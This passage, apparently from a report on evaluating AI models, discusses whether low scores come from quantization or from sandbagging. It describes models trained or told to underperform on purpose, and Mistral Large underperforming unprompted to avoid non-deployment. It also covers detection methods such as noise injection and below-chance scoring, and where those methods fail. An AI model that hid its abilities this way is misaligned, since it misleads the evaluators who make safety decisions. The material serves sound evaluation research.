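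Next, the evaluator sorts the tasks by number of steps. The 4-bit copy loses 1 point on the shortest third, 4 on the middle third and 10 on the longest. The endpoint loses 2, 6 and 13 points on the same thirds. On the short tests, the 4-bit copy loses less than a point, which fits the endpoint's normal scores there. Finally, the host's more expensive BF16 endpoint scores 46% on the benchmark, so raising the precision recovers 6 of the 7 points between the 4-bit endpoint and the official weights.

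Low precision explains roughly half of the original 12-point shortfall, and failed attempts explain 2 points. The official weights still score 3 points below trend, but a trend drawn from other benchmarks can easily be off by that much, so the evaluator has no reason to suspect sandbagging.

If the evaluator's own 4-bit copy had scored 46%, the host's software or rounding method would have been a likelier cause of the shortfall than the number of bits. If the official weights had scored 40% in BF16, precision would not have explained the shortfall, and the evaluator would have had to examine the agent software, the trend and the possibility of concealed ability.

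### Whether rounding can single out a subject

Rounding software processes numbers without any information about what they are used for. If a model scores normally in chemistry, biology and programming but badly on questions about chemical weapons, pathogens and hacking, rounding seems an unlikely cause. That pattern would point to sandbagging or another cause that depends on content, such as refusals, a host's safety filter or training meant to remove the knowledge.

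This argument is sound only if the dangerous and harmless questions are alike in every other way that affects how much damage rounding does, and often they aren't. A hacking test may require dozens of tool calls, while the general knowledge test it is compared with requires only a one-letter answer. Rounding does more damage to long and difficult tasks, so it can cause a loss that appears to depend on the subject.

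Kaplan found that the loss from low precision can vary widely within one subject. A language model judge rated answers from Qwen2.5-7B on a seven-point scale. Rounding the weights to 3 bits lowered ratings by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics problems. Ratings fell by 0.5 points on English prose and 0.9 on Chinese. At 4 bits, the overall loss was within the limit Kaplan had set for a negligible loss.

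Evaluators can correct for this with matched harmless controls. For a hacking task, a control might be an ordinary debugging task with the same tools, a similar number of steps and the same success rate in the reference deployment. The quantity to test is the excess loss:

excess = (loss on dangerous tasks) − (loss on matched harmless tasks)

If the score on dangerous tasks falls from 60% to 45% and the score on the controls falls from 60% to 47%, the dangerous tasks lose only 2 points more than the controls, so their subject matter explains little of the drop. If the controls fall only to 58%, the excess is 13 points and needs another explanation. This excess includes the errors of both measurements, so each set needs about twice as many questions as a simple comparison would.

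Matching can't remove every difference. Developers may filter dangerous material out of the training data, and the sample text used to tune the rounding may contain none of it. Rounding can hurt a model more in languages with scarce training data or unsuitable sample text. The same might be true of dangerous subjects, though this is only an analogy. A rerun at native precision avoids the problem, because any gap that remains can't come from rounding.

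An even loss across subjects doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance either. In the exercise run by Taylor and colleagues, one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, underperformed on everything from common-sense questions to tic-tac-toe. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges that involved tools. A badly quantized model might also struggle on such tasks, so the pattern of scores alone might not distinguish Oak from one.

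### Precision as an excuse

The opposite mistake is to say that a model "was probably quantized" without investigating further. This explanation is tempting because it is often plausible and accuses nobody of deception, and it is hard to refute without rerunning the benchmark. Measured losses at 4 bits range from zero to tens of points depending on the model, method and task, so some form of 4-bit rounding could account for almost any shortfall. Careful 8-bit rounding is much less likely to explain a large gap.

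Several parties can benefit when nobody tests whether low precision caused a low score. A developer can blame third-party hosts for a disappointing result. A host can blame the number format when its own software is at fault, which could have happened with the suspected vLLM bug. A developer whose model scored suspiciously low on a test of dangerous abilities can offer low precision as an innocent explanation.

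If an evaluator ran a quantized copy of a released model and it scored low, the evaluator has to test the model again at native precision before relying on the score for a safety decision. If rounding lowered the score, the official weights may be more dangerous than the score suggests, because the evaluator tested a weaker copy than the one the developer released. Otherwise, the shortfall is still unexplained.

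A rerun can be too small to detect a real loss. Two single runs on 198 questions would probably miss a 5-point loss, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" between a 4-bit copy and the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models (2026)* examines whether published claims of lossless compression have enough evidence, and calculates how many test items such a claim needs. A claim that quantization caused a shortfall should meet the same standard, and should state the size of the loss and its margin of error.

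### Tests for concealed ability

If a shortfall persists at native precision, methods from sandbagging research may help, although none is reliable on its own. Basing expectations only on a model's size is particularly risky. One harmless model in the exercise was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger. The testers expected more of it than of the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, found its mistakes suspicious, and ended up 95% confident that it was sandbagging.

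In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the behaviour that holds the score down before it destroys the ability itself. They raised the noise in about 100 small steps, repeated this with five random draws, and calculated

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

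For models working normally, the ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. Taking the best of about 500 noisy runs can push it slightly above 1 by chance. For models instructed or trained to underperform, the ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. Mistral Large also underperformed without being told to, after reading a note that said it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. Noise raised its score on 30 problems from 67% to 100%.

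Taylor and colleagues later got weaker results when they tried a similar method on Cedar and Oak, models that had learned to imitate a real weaker model. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well, with considerable overlap. Models that had only been prompted to underperform still showed ratios of about 2. The method therefore seems to detect crude sandbagging better than careful imitation.

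Training was better at recovering hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues trained each model on a single correct solution from a stronger model, which brought both sandbagging models back to at least their full performance. But it also added 10 points to one harmless model's score on graduate-level science questions and 10 points to the trusted comparison model's score on a reasoning test. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges after training, although its password had raised its score by only 13. A rise after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding anything.

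If an evaluator trains a 4-bit copy of a model and its score rises, the training may have removed sandbagging, repaired rounding errors or taught the model the format of the test. Training the official weights at native precision rules out the repair of rounding errors.

Another approach is to look for scores below chance. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should do about as well as guessing, so a much lower score suggests that they recognized the right answers and avoided them. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to underperform on ten-option questions in four subjects. The lowest score for any model in any subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time, wherever the right answer was.

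Larger models can behave differently. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions at a set fraction of their ability. Both scored 1.2% when the fraction was low enough. A model that always picked the letter with the fewest correct answers would have scored about 24%, so these models must have used their knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

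A score below chance would be strong evidence against rounding as the cause, provided the answers were valid. Quantized models can score below chance because they fail to name any option, as one of Soualhi's small models did in Russian, so evaluators should calculate the score over valid answers only. A strong preference for one answer letter is more ambiguous, since quantization can strengthen a bias the model already had. Running the official weights on the same questions shows whether the preference disappears at native precision.

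The absence of such signs proves little. Gan and colleagues also trained a model to reach chosen lower scores by imitating a smaller one. On multiple-choice questions the imitation was detectable, because up to 97% of the model's new wrong answers were the same letter. But when the model had to call software tools, its errors closely resembled those of the smaller model.

### Quantization as the perturbation

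Rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, much as adding noise does, so an evaluator could in principle use rounding to look for hidden ability. No published study appears to have tested this. Two experiments offer incidental evidence that rounding doesn't reliably stop a model from underperforming when instructed to. Cacioli's models all ran at about 5 bits, and one still followed the instruction to do badly. Tice and colleagues used a quantized copy of Llama-3.1-70B, which also underperformed when told to. Adding noise raised its scores by 56% to 174%.

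The closest research is on *unlearning*, or training a model to forget particular material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models trained this way, with safeguards for their other abilities, retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after plain 4-bit rounding.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes this to the small size of the weight changes. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.130 to 0.135. With a quantization step of 0.04, both values round to 0.12, so the change is lost. If this happens to most weights, rounding restores the original behaviour.

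The effect depends on how the developer did the unlearning. Changes made with a method called *KUDA* (2026) mostly survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026), 4-bit rounding increased word-for-word recall of the forgotten text by about 25 points in one set of models, but by only about 2 points in another set whose weights had been rounded randomly up or down during training.

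Rounding could also undo training that conceals an ability if that training changes the weights only slightly. A 4-bit copy might then score higher than the official weights on the concealed subject, even though rounding normally lowers scores. A one-sided test for losses, such as the one Kübler and colleagues use, would miss this, so an evaluator comparing the two copies should also test for gains.
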